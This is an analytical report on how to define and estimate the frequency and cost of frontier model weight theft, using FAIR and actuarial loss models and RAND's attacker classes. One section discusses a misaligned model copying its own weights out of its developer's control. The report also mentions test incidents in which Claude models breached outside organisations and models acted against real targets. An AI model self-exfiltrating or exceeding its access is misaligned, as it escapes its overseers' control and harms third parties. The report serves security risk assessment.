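# Estimating the probability and cost of frontier AI model weight theft

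## What counts as the theft of model weights

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which hold what the model has learned. During training, software adjusts billions or even trillions of them until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell only access to those models over the internet. A thief who copied the weights would have the trained model without having paid to train it.

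Insurers and risk analysts typically quantify a danger like this by estimating how many losses occur in a year and multiplying by the cost of one loss. This requires agreement on what counts as one loss, which exists for house fires but not for stolen weights. Depending on the definition, the same few years contain no thefts, about a dozen, or nearly two hundred million.

### The file and its copies

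RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, estimated that the weights of frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable of their day) take up terabytes of storage, relying on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. The leading developers do not publish the size of their current models, but a model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive and takes a little under half an hour to send over a ten-gigabit connection. If the thief rounds each weight to half a byte, which reduces the model's quality somewhat, the file shrinks to 500 gigabytes. A transfer of that size is still easier to detect than the theft of a password, which helps the defender somewhat.

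A model's weights always exist in more than one copy. During training, they sit in the memory of thousands of chips, and the software regularly saves copies, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. Researchers load further copies to test the model and train it more. To serve customers, the developer puts the weights on groups of chips in several data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies. As RAND pointed out, the need to keep these services online limits how far a developer can isolate the machines. But most people who work with a model need only its answers, so the developer can give them an interface that returns answers and does not allow them to copy the weights.

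### How stolen weights differ from other stolen data

"Theft" is a slightly odd word here because, as with all stolen data, the owner still has the weights afterwards and so may never notice. Most stolen data also cannot be recovered, but a company can reset stolen passwords and a bank can cancel stolen cards, which makes the stolen copy worth much less. Developers cannot change or switch off a thief's copy of the weights, and it loses value only as better models appear.

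A stolen trade secret is a closer comparison, but a competitor who steals a design still has to build the machine, whereas stolen weights come from a model that has already been trained. RAND listed only two other things a thief needs: computing power to run the model, which it estimated at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief might infer from the weight file. According to figures RAND cited, training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023.

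The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer filters requests, keeps logs and bans accounts through its own servers, so these controls don't apply to a copy run elsewhere. A stolen model that was trained to refuse dangerous requests still tends to refuse them, but anyone who has the weights can remove this behavior with further training.

### Leaks by people who were given the weights

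As a first definition, weight theft is an unauthorised party obtaining a usable copy of weights that the developer keeps private. An intelligence service that breaks into a data centre and takes the file clearly fits this definition, but the cases people cite are harder to classify.

In February 2023 Meta sent the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later someone posted the files on a public forum for anyone to download. RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model was permanently leaked, and its notes cite LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive attributed the January 2024 leak of its model to an employee of an early customer that had received it.

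For anyone worried about misuse, the LLaMA leak was equivalent to a theft, because the weights were out and Meta could not recall them. An estimated theft rate should still exclude it, because no intruder took the weights from Meta. Meta gave copies to many people outside the company, on conditions, and somebody broke those conditions. How often that happens depends on how many copies a company gives out and to whom. Such leaks are very weak evidence about how often attackers get past the defences of companies that give out no copies, which include the developers whose risk is in question.

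"Keeps private" must mean that the developer has given no outsider a copy to hold for the outsider's own purposes. Weights that a cloud company stores on the developer's behalf are still private, so a burglar who took them from there would commit weight theft. An employee who carried a copy home would too, even if they were allowed to run the model, because permission to use a model doesn't include permission to copy it.

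### Use without a copy

In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a breach at its data-labelling vendors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential software uses to send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was not open to the general public. The contractors' access to it lacked the filters that block requests about biological weapons. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

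Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that same month that a group had gained access to Mythos Preview with the help of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had guessed the model's location from information exposed in an earlier leak, and it still had access at the time of the report. Neither account makes clear whether this was the same incident or a second one, so even the number of break-ins at one company in one month is uncertain.

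The contractors' case suggests a test for weight theft, which is whether the other party could still run the model after the developer cancelled every account and key. The contractors could not, so theirs was a case of unauthorised use. If that counted as weight theft, so would every stolen key, and key theft is common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one case in which criminals stole a key to an AI service and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

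### Imitation

Distillation passes that test but still falls outside the definition. The distiller sends a model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for a covert, industrial-scale campaign to distil someone else's model without authorisation, usually through fake accounts. The company attributed such campaigns to seven labs in China. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models.

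The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a similar accusation in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies in September 2026. They named six companies and said the campaigns had begun by late 2024. The companies sent their requests under false names through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers.

There is a reasonable case for calling distillation theft. The agencies say that distillers save a great deal of time and money in building a frontier model, which is much of what a thief would want. Anthropic adds that the safeguards in its models do not carry over to the distilled model, just as they would not last long in stolen weights. Banning the distillers' accounts also cannot undo the distillation once the new model exists.

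Still, the distiller ends up with a different model, which has its own weights, perhaps a different architecture, and only the abilities that the recorded answers conveyed. The defences also differ. A developer counters distillation by checking who its customers are and looking for unusual patterns of use, but neither measure protects checkpoints stored on a badly secured server. A rate that combined distillation with weight theft would therefore change with spending on defences against distillation, even if the weights were no better protected. RAND uses a wider scope that includes "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, so its estimates may not be directly comparable with others.

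What counts as one distillation event is also unclear. It could be a company, a campaign, a targeted model, a fake account or a single exchange, and nothing in the activity itself favours one of these units.

### Fragments and know-how

Outsiders can sometimes extract real weights through a public interface. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). This layer is a large matrix. At each step, the model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by the matrix to get a score for every token that could come next. There are tens of thousands of possible tokens, but the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent directions, however many queries one sends. Someone who collects more than *h* lists can therefore work out *h*, and then the matrix itself, up to a change of coordinates.

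People outside the company obtained these private weights, but they did not obtain a model they could run. In GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published, the corresponding matrix has 12,288 by 50,257 entries, or about 0.6 billion of the model's 175 billion weights, a third of one per cent. The word "usable" is meant to exclude cases like this. A copy is usable if it is complete enough to run with most of the original's ability, so a compressed version qualifies, but a single layer or an encrypted file without its key does not. A copy can be usable even if the thief doesn't own enough chips to run it, because the thief can rent chips or pass the file on.

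Theft of know-how may do as much harm as theft of weights, but it needs separate treatment because nobody can date or count the losses, so their frequency cannot be measured. Developers guard their algorithmic insights, the techniques and design choices that make one training run work better than another, and a rival might value these above any particular set of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identified 44 ways to attack them. The insights are generally not stored in one file but scattered over code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to give one away. If an engineer changes employers and remembers how the old training runs worked, it is hard to say whether anything has been stolen, let alone how many times.

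### A model that copies itself out

In the last case, a model copies its own weights out of the company's control, with no human thief involved. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 treats "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of eight routes by which a misaligned model could cause catastrophe, according to thezvi's AI commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic thinks it would probably detect and contain such an escape, but thezvi was not convinced that the company could reliably stop one in future.

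If a model installed a copy of its own weights on an outside server, the developer would be in the same position as if people had stolen them, with a working copy beyond its reach. It makes sense to count this as weight theft but record the cause separately, since its frequency would not depend on the number of hostile governments and criminal gangs. Models have already crossed boundaries that their developers meant to hold. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Nine days earlier, in July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed a similar break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Breaking into an outside server is still a lesser step than installing a copy of the weights there.

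### What the count depends on

Under this definition, the public record contains no confirmed weight theft. Each row below loosens the definition a little further and includes everything counted in the rows above it, except the last row, which recounts distillation by number of exchanges.

| What counts as an event | Events on record, early 2023 to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A usable copy of private weights, taken without permission | None confirmed |
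| Also leaks by people who had been given the weights | 1 or 2 |
| Also unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | 2 to 4 |
| Also distillation, counted by company | 10 to 12 |
| The same, with distillation counted by exchange | About 190 million |

The company count combines the seven labs that Anthropic named with the six that NSA, CISA and FBI named. Five labs appear on both lists, so the total is eight. The exchange count is the sum of the figures Anthropic gave for five of the seven labs it named, over periods ranging from two weeks to three months.

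Ten to twelve events in just under four years is about three a year across the industry. Multiplying that rate by the cost of losing a frontier model outright would give a large but worthless estimate of annual losses, because none of these events was a loss of that kind. The empty first row is harder to base an estimate on, but it covers the relevant kind of loss.

Weight theft occurs when a party obtains a usable copy of a developer's private weights through unauthorised copying. The party may be an outsider, an employee or the model itself. A copy is usable if it runs with most of the original's ability, and weights are private if the developer has not given outsiders copies for their own use. One intrusion counts as one theft, regardless of how many models the thief takes or how many further copies follow. The date of the theft is the day the weights leave the developer's control, even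 if the developer finds out years later.

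## How loss-frequency and loss-magnitude models work

Security teams often use a standard called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) to estimate how many losses will occur in a year and how much each will cost. Actuaries use a more mathematical version of the same idea to price insurance. Both methods are easiest to understand for losses that happen fairly often, such as ransomware and stolen customer records.

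### The steps of a FAIR analysis

The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The analyst starts by describing one kind of loss in a sentence, such as "a criminal gang encrypts a company's servers and demands payment to unlock them". The sentence has to identify the attacker, the asset and the party that bears the loss, normally the asset's owner. The analyst then counts only the costs to that party.

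Next comes frequency:

loss frequency = attempt frequency × success probability

Suppose a company faces four serious ransomware attempts a year and 5% of them succeed. It should expect 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 losses a year, or one every five years on average.

An analyst can break both factors down further. Attempt frequency is how often attackers come into contact with the asset, multiplied by the probability that they then act. That probability depends on their expected gain, effort and risk of being caught. Success probability is the chance that an attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences, with both expressed as percentiles of the attacker population. Defences at the 95th percentile stop all but the most capable 5% of attackers. If the attackers who try are a representative sample of that population, 5% of attempts succeed. If only the more capable half try, 10% succeed.

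There is no unit for measuring an attacker's skill. The *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), the version of the standard published by the FAIR Institute, a professional body, describes capability as an abstract measurement rather than an empirical one.

Many analyses can skip these details. The Open Group advises analysts to estimate at the highest level for which they have good data, so a company with ten years of ransomware records can estimate loss frequency by counting incidents. Without such records, the analyst has to calculate it from its component factors. According to the FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Framework for Effective Cyber Risk Management* (2025), analysts have traditionally relied on specialists' estimates of those factors.

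Loss magnitude, the other half of the calculation, is the cost of one loss. The Open Group sorts costs into six forms: lost productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. Some follow directly from the attack, such as the investigators' bill and the sales lost while the servers are down. Others arise only if outsiders react, for instance if customers sue, so the analyst also estimates how likely a reaction is. Harm to customers counts only if it costs the company money through a lawsuit, a fine or lost business.

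Analysts enter each quantity as a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The Open Group recommends testing the range by imagining a choice between winning $1,000 if the true value falls within it and winning $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who would rather spin the wheel has less than 90% confidence in the range and should widen it.

### The actuarial version

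An actuary treats both the number of losses and the cost of each one as random. Actuaries usually start by modeling the number with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ losses a year, the probability of exactly k losses in a year is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. If ransomware attempts against a company follow a Poisson distribution with a rate of 4 a year, and each has an independent 5% chance of success, then successful attacks also follow a Poisson distribution, with a rate of 0.2 a year. The company has an 82% chance of no losses in a year, a 16% chance of exactly one, and just under a 2% chance of two or more.

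Actuaries often model the cost of each loss with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. It suits costs because they cannot be negative and are occasionally very large. Its two parameters are the median and sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm, which measures spread. Suppose the median ransomware loss is $1m and sigma is 1.5. One loss in twenty then costs more than about $12m. These large losses pull the mean up to e^(1.5²/2) times the median, or about $3.1m.

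The expected annual loss is 0.2 × $3.1m, or about $0.6m. This average describes any actual year poorly, because the company loses nothing in four years out of five and sometimes loses far more than $0.6m. The standard deviation of the annual loss is about $4.2m, seven times the mean.

Analysts therefore usually simulate the whole distribution, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. For one imaginary year, a computer draws a number of losses from the Poisson distribution, draws a cost for each from the lognormal, and adds up the costs. It repeats this perhaps 100,000 times, and the analyst works out what fraction of the years exceeded each amount. Plotted on a graph, these fractions form a loss exceedance curve. For the ransomware example, it passes through these points:

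| Annual loss | Chance of exceeding it in one year |
|---|---|
| $0 | 18% |
| $1m | 10% |
| $10m | 1.3% |
| $50m | 0.1% |

A company that could survive losing $10m but not $50m learns more from this table than from the mean.

The arithmetic assumes that the factors are independent, an assumption that often fails when one analysis covers very different attackers. Suppose a tenth of the ransomware attempts come from an expert gang that succeeds 32% of the time and costs its victims $10m per successful attack. The other gangs succeed 2% of the time and cost their victims $1m. Averaged over all attempts, the success rate is 5% and the cost if an attack succeeds is $1.9m. With four attempts a year, multiplying these averages gives an expected annual loss of $0.38m. The correct figure is $1.35m, because the gang that succeeds most often also does the most damage per attack. The Open Group therefore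 recommends a separate analysis for each group of attackers when their capabilities differ significantly. Anyone estimating weight theft would need to do this, since the possible thieves range from amateurs to intelligence services.

### Heavy tails

In the ransomware example, the costliest 5% of losses account for 44% of the total cost. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Its mean depends mostly on events that seldom appear in the data and is very sensitive to the assumed spread. Raising sigma from 1.5 to 2 leaves the median loss at $1m but more than doubles the mean, from $3.1m to $7.4m.

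Researchers disagree about how heavy-tailed cyber losses are. Most of their evidence concerns data breaches, which they measure by the number of personal records exposed. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008. They found that, above about 70,000 records, the probability that a breach exposes at least V records is proportional to 1/V^0.7.

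An exponent below 1 makes the mean breach size infinite. With an exponent of 0.7, a breach ten times as large is only about five times as rare (10^0.7 is roughly 5), so breaches between 1 million and 10 million records contribute about twice as much to the mean as those between 100,000 and 1 million. Each further tenfold band contributes about twice as much as the one before, without end. The average of past breaches would therefore never settle down, because sooner or later a new breach would be far larger than all the earlier ones.

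In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) reached a less alarming conclusion from 2,253 American breaches made public between 2005 and 2015. They found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over the decade. Heavy-tailed distributions produce large jumps from year to year by chance, and they thought industry reports had mistaken these jumps for a trend. Of the more than 20 distributions they tried, a standard statistical test rejected all but the lognormal, which has a finite mean. They argued that the pattern Maillart and Sornette had found in the largest breaches is indistinguishable from the tail of a lognormal.

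The two positions are closer than they appear for anyone who has to estimate the mean. Edwards and colleagues' fit to malicious breaches implies a sigma of about 3.3, which makes the mean breach over 200 times the median and puts about 95% of the records in the largest 5% of breaches. Even with nearly 800 malicious breaches in the fit, the statistical uncertainty in sigma alone allows a mean from about 130 to 380 times the median.

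An infinite mean is also impossible in practice, because the world contains a finite number of records. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) kept the 1/V form but added a maximum breach size, which makes the mean finite. Wheatley and colleagues estimated the maximum at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half within five years. But the data collected in 2018 for *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) included a breach of three billion records. The lognormal parameters that Edwards and colleagues published imply a chance of well under 1% that a breach of that size would come to light within three years. Both models had fitted past breaches well but greatly underestimated the chance of the one that contributed most to the total.

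Breach costs can have a less heavy tail than the number of records lost, because large breaches cost less per record. The 2019 paper cites one estimate that cost grows in proportion to the number of records raised to the power 0.76, and another that puts the power at 0.3. Ignoring the scatter around each estimate, dividing Maillart and Sornette's exponent of 0.7 for records by these powers gives exponents for cost of 0.92 and 2.3. The first implies an infinite mean cost because it is below 1, while the second implies a finite mean. The 0.3 estimate is probably the better guide to the tail, since it draws on much larger breaches, while the 0.76 estimate covers breaches of at most about 100,000 records.

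### How well the models do on ordinary losses

The models do reasonably well away from the extremes. Edwards and colleagues fitted theirs to data up to September 2014 and simulated the following year. The actual number of records breached fell within the model's 95% interval, even though the year included the theft of 80 million records from the health insurer Anthem. The Poisson distribution described the daily count of all breaches very badly, perhaps because different kinds of breach occur at different rates. It did fit breaches of 500,000 records or more, which is mildly encouraging for applying it to rare and serious events.

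Wheatley and colleagues forecast how many records hackers would expose in the United States in the second half of 2018. Their median prediction was 0.5 billion, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The actual figure was close to the median. One such result is weak evidence about whether 5% was the right probability for the extreme outcome, which would take decades of forecasts to check.

Forecasts of cost are much less precise. Edwards and colleagues projected the cost of American breaches over three years using two formulas. A flat cost per record gave a range of $8.9 billion to $179 billion, while a formula in which larger breaches cost less per record gave $3.9 billion to $19.9 billion. Both projections used the same model of the number and size of breaches.

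Records of actual financial losses also have long tails. Wheatley and colleagues report figures from Eling and Wirfs, who in 2019 examined 1,579 breach-related losses of more than $100,000 in a commercial database. The median was $1.5m and the mean $43m, almost 29 times as much. In the ransomware example, the mean is only three times the median. Some of the difference probably comes from pooling many organisations, whose losses vary more than those of a single company. Still, an analyst who kept the $1m median but used the database's ratio would put the company's expected annual loss at nearly $6m instead of $0.6m. *Cyber loss model risk translates to premium mispricing and risk sensitivity* (Peters, Malavasi and colleagues, 2023) examines how such uncertainty, about both the model and its parameters, leads insurers to misprice cyber cover.

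In a broader review of the evidence, Woods and Böhme (2021) concluded that cyber losses are not exceptional, either in their typical size or at the extremes, which supports using methods developed for other business losses. They also showed that simple statistics can make security measures look useless or even harmful, because companies with more to steal tend both to spend more on security and to attract more attacks. This matters for FAIR analyses because an analyst deciding whether a measure is worth buying has to estimate how far it lowers the probability that an attack succeeds.

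### The case for applying the method to weights

All these models learned from hundreds or thousands of recorded losses, while the public record contains no confirmed weight theft. Someone who wants to use the method anyway has to defend four premises:

1. Analysts can define weight theft clearly enough to count it.
2. They can put upper and lower bounds on how often it happens.
3. They can put upper and lower bounds on what it costs.
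4. The resulting range of losses is narrow enough to change somebody's decision.

The argument does not require a precise estimate. FAIR analysts routinely work with ranges, and a developer choosing between two security budgets may only need to know whether the expected loss is above or below some threshold.

A definition that separates theft from leaks, unauthorised use and distillation mostly satisfies the first premise, but it conflicts with FAIR in one respect. The Open Group counts a loss only once somebody has observed it, and until then treats the event as an attempt. This is reasonable for ransomware, whose victims know they have been attacked. But weight theft may go unnoticed, and under this rule the most skilful thefts would count as failed attempts, making the estimated probability of success too low. Analysts of weight theft therefore have to include unnoticed thefts in their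 estimates, even though the developer may not be able to check the number.

FAIR estimates are also limited to losses borne by the asset's owner. If a thief used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals' losses would count only if they led to costs for the developer. A government deciding how much security to require would need to run the analysis again for losses to the public.

The frequency of weight theft is harder to bound than that of ransomware because there is no count of past losses. The analyst has to estimate the number of attempts and the probability that each succeeds, then multiply them. The Poisson assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful when attackers adapt to new defences and each new model is more valuable than the last.

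The cost premise must hold even when losses are heavy-tailed. The developer's own losses are capped because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. This cap is more reliable than the 200-million-record maximum of 2015 because it does not depend on the size of past losses. The harm to everyone else has no such limit, so an estimate that includes it may depend almost entirely on how the analyst treats the worst cases.

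Anyone can satisfy the premises about frequency and cost by choosing very wide bounds, so the argument depends mostly on the last premise. The Open Group gives the example of estimating a Boeing 787's wingspan. A range of 10 to 300 feet is almost certainly right, but it doesn't help someone building a hangar for the plane. The Open Group calls an estimate "usefully precise" when more precision would not change or improve the decision, so whether a range is precise enough depends on the decision.

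In the ransomware example, suppose the company knows only that between 2% and 10% of attempts succeed. Its expected annual loss is then between $0.25m and $1.2m. A measure that halved the success probability would save between $0.12m and $0.6m a year. If the measure costs $100,000 a year, it is worth buying even at the low end of that range. If it costs $300,000 a year, the company would have to find out more about the success probability before deciding.

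The ranges for weight theft are likely to be much wider. Suppose an analyst's 90% ranges span a factor of ten for the attempt frequency, ten for the success probability and one hundred for the mean cost. The product of the three upper bounds is then 10,000 times the product of the three lower bounds. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 90% range for the expected annual loss spans a factor of about 280, for example from $1m to $280m. A measure that halved the success probability would then be worth between $0.5m and $140m a year. The developer should buy it at $300,000 a year and refuse it at $200m, but at most prices in between, the developer could not tell from the estimate whether to buy it.

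## How often capable attackers would try

The number of serious attempts to steal a developer's weights each year depends on the type of attacker. Thousands of people can test leaked passwords on a company's login page, but only a few governments can spend years recruiting its engineers. The first step in estimating how often attempts occur is therefore to sort attackers into classes.

### Five classes of attack

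RAND sorted attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone, skilled groups on low-priority targets |
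| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or one insider | $1m | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10m | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1bn | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The budget covers one operation and excludes what the attacker already has. At OC4, $10m shared among 100 people for a year is only $100,000 each, but a state can also use wiretaps, legal cover and hacking tools it acquired long ago. RAND noted that one more attack costs such a state much less than developing the means of attack did.

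The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence service can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, though it can run far fewer at OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who use the same scale, estimate the leading states' capacity at more than 100 OC4 operations a year, with OC5 limited to the handful of operations those states care about most. A state could add an AI developer to its OC4 targets without giving up much, but an OC5 operation against the developer would have to displace one of the state's top priorities, such as an operation against a rival's nuclear programme.

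Figures that RAND collected suggest capacity on this scale. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. North Korea allegedly spends $400m to $800m a year on hacking. That would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations at full budget, but it is less than the $1bn ceiling for a single OC5 operation.

These numbers cover all targets, so an analyst still has to guess what share of operations would go after weights. If three states each run 200 OC4 operations a year, and between 0.5% and 5% of them aim at weights, the whole industry would face 3 to 30 attempts a year. This method doesn't work for OC5, because a state that runs about five such operations has no meaningful share to estimate. The number of attempts depends on whether its government has made weights a priority, and that single decision can raise the number from zero to one.

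For the least capable attackers, it is hard to decide what counts as an attempt. Automated attacks reach every company on the internet many times a day, but hardly any target model weights. Including them would raise the attempt frequency into the thousands and lower the success probability to nearly zero. It is more useful to count only operations aimed at the weights, and to count each one once even if it lasts for years.

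### Separate rates for separate attackers

A single rate for all five classes would hide the most dangerous attackers, as averaging did in the ransomware example. The rates also have different causes, since OC3 attempts increase with the number of capable criminals and OC5 attempts depend on decisions by a few governments.

Insiders need their own attempt rate, although RAND put them in OC3 with criminal gangs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that defending against either group takes a comparable investment. That is a good reason to group them when designing defences, but not when estimating how often they try. The expected number of insider attempts is the number of people with access multiplied by the chance that each one tries. If 500 employees can reach the weights and one in 5,000 tries in a given year, the developer faces 0.1 insider attempts a year. Halving the number of people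 with access would halve that rate without changing the number of gangs. If a foreign intelligence service recruits one of those employees, the analyst should count the attempt only under the state's operations, to avoid counting it twice.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the attackers that its protections for weights are not designed to stop: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. Because there are only about ten non-state groups, an analyst could look at what each has stolen before, which is probably more informative than a rate for the whole class.

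How often a model would try to copy itself out depends on how often people run it and under what conditions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with their usual safeguards off and internet access on. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, the models acted against real targets in ten of those runs (8%). The most serious case was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. That is very different from copying weights, so the 8% figure cannot serve as a rate of attempted escape. But developers run their models so often that even a one-in-a-million behaviour could occur daily.

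### What a thief stands to gain

Banerjee's short essay *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists several uses for a stolen model. A thief could remove its safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons development, sell it to another state, or publish it in the belief that AI should be open to everyone. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model, if it would speed up a lagging country's own AI research.

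Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an internal model stronger than its public ones and no current plans to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to thezvi, the model scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Thezvi thought theft of the model would be "extremely bad".

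States already steal commercial technology. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Anthropic's account of the ShinyHunters criminal collective suggests extortion as another motive, which Banerjee leaves out. Members steal a company's data and threaten to publish it unless the company pays. Model weights would suit extortion well, since the criminals would need neither a buyer nor the chips to run the model.

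Other motives do depend on chips. Banerjee points out that a state such as Russia could not sell access to a stolen model at OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the computing infrastructure. Private use is much cheaper. At RAND's 2024 estimate of at most half a cent per thousand tokens, $1m buys at least 200 billion tokens, which is plenty for many kinds of intelligence work but probably not for a national research programme.

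Retaliation also deters some uses of a stolen model more than others. A state that offered the model to the public would risk a diplomatic crisis, and Banerjee describes how the developer could prove the theft by training the model in advance to react to a secret passphrase, then trying the passphrase on the suspect copy. A state that kept the model to itself would avoid that test, but developers might still notice the break-in and tighten security so much that the attacker had only "one chance". Banerjee would not be surprised if attackers had many. If they have only one, a patient state would wait for an especially valuable model, and attempts would cluster around a few models instead of occurring at a constant rate.

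The deterrent is probably strongest for companies. Cloud providers would have a high chance of success, because they run the machines that hold other companies' weights. But a commenter on *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post about Anthropic's security commitments, doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. A company caught stealing weights would lose the trust of its other customers, which is worth more to the provider than one model.

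A simple inequality brings these considerations together. An attacker who weighs costs and benefits will try if

*p* × (*V* − *A*) > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the stolen weights, *A* is the value of the best alternative, and *c* is the cost of the attempt, including the expected cost of retaliation. The alternative is subtracted because the attacker could have it without stealing anything. If an OC4 operation costs $10m and has a 10% chance of success, the weights must be worth over $100m more than the alternative. An OC5 operation that costs $1bn and succeeds half the time requires a difference of more than $2bn. A state would probably pay that only for a military or research advantage that it expected to last.

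### Whether alternatives prevent theft or encourage it

Distillation and open-weight models, which anyone can download, both raise *A*. The distillers whom American agencies accused in September 2026 drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The technology blogger dshr (2026) points out that distillers can spread their requests over every closed model with the ability they want, and need fewer requests as open-weight models catch up. Distillation can also serve governments. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that foreign labs can pass what they extract to military and intelligence services.

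Distillation also carries less legal risk than theft. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks distillation as the labs describe it is very unlikely to support a trade secret claim under current American law, though using false identities could support a computer fraud claim. Someone who breaks into a data centre has no such defence. Many would-be thieves must see distilling a model or downloading an open one as the better option.

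Anthropic's August 2026 risk report predicts the opposite. According to the security blogger's commentary, stricter customer checks, limits on unlogged use and defences against distillation all make it harder to use a model without safeguards, so stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. Governments can also close legal routes to a model. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that in June 2026 the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and that the company had to withdraw both because it could not easily comply.

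Both arguments are about *A*, and both can be right. Suppose the stolen weights are worth $500m to an attacker, the alternative is worth $400m, the chance of success is 10% and the attempt costs $8m. The expected gain is 10% of the $100m difference, or $10m, so the attacker tries. If open-weight models improve until the alternative is worth $450m, the expected gain drops to $5m and the attacker does not try. If the developer blocks distillation and the alternative falls to $200m, the expected gain rises to $30m, and the theft would be worth attempting even at three times the cost.

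For models on public sale, alternatives to theft such as distillation probably still prevent more thefts than closing them off would cause. Anthropic's defences against distillation, which include rewriting the notes a model produces between steps of a task, clearly reduced how much a copycat model improved at coding and hacking. The results for biology were mixed, and the company calls the defences "not yet highly robust". Blocking a distiller's fake accounts also leads to new theft attempts only where the distiller, or a government behind it, already has the means to steal the weights.

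Outsiders cannot distil an unreleased model because they cannot query it, and an open-weight model is a poor replacement for one that is ahead of everything on the market. These alternatives to theft are therefore likely to prevent fewer attempts on unreleased models, so an analyst should estimate those attempts separately.

### AI as a substitute for skill

RAND measured attackers' capability by the number of people involved, but each person can do more in 2026. Anthropic reported in September that a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each sustained attacks on multiple victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. One criminal used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in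 about 34 hours. In a third, the attacker went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

Outside experts see the same trend. In June 2026, CyberScoop reported their view that models such as Mythos can let even low-level criminals do serious damage. In the working draft *AI security policy*, ekr (2026) judged that AI currently favours attackers over defenders and may do so for some time.

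RAND's definitions can accommodate this because they compare an operation with what a team of a given size could do. One person whose AI agents match ten experienced professionals already counts as OC3. AI therefore moves attackers up the scale, and a small shift can matter because the lower classes are much larger. If there were 1,000 groups at OC2 and 50 at OC3, moving 5% of the OC2 groups up to OC3 would double the number there.

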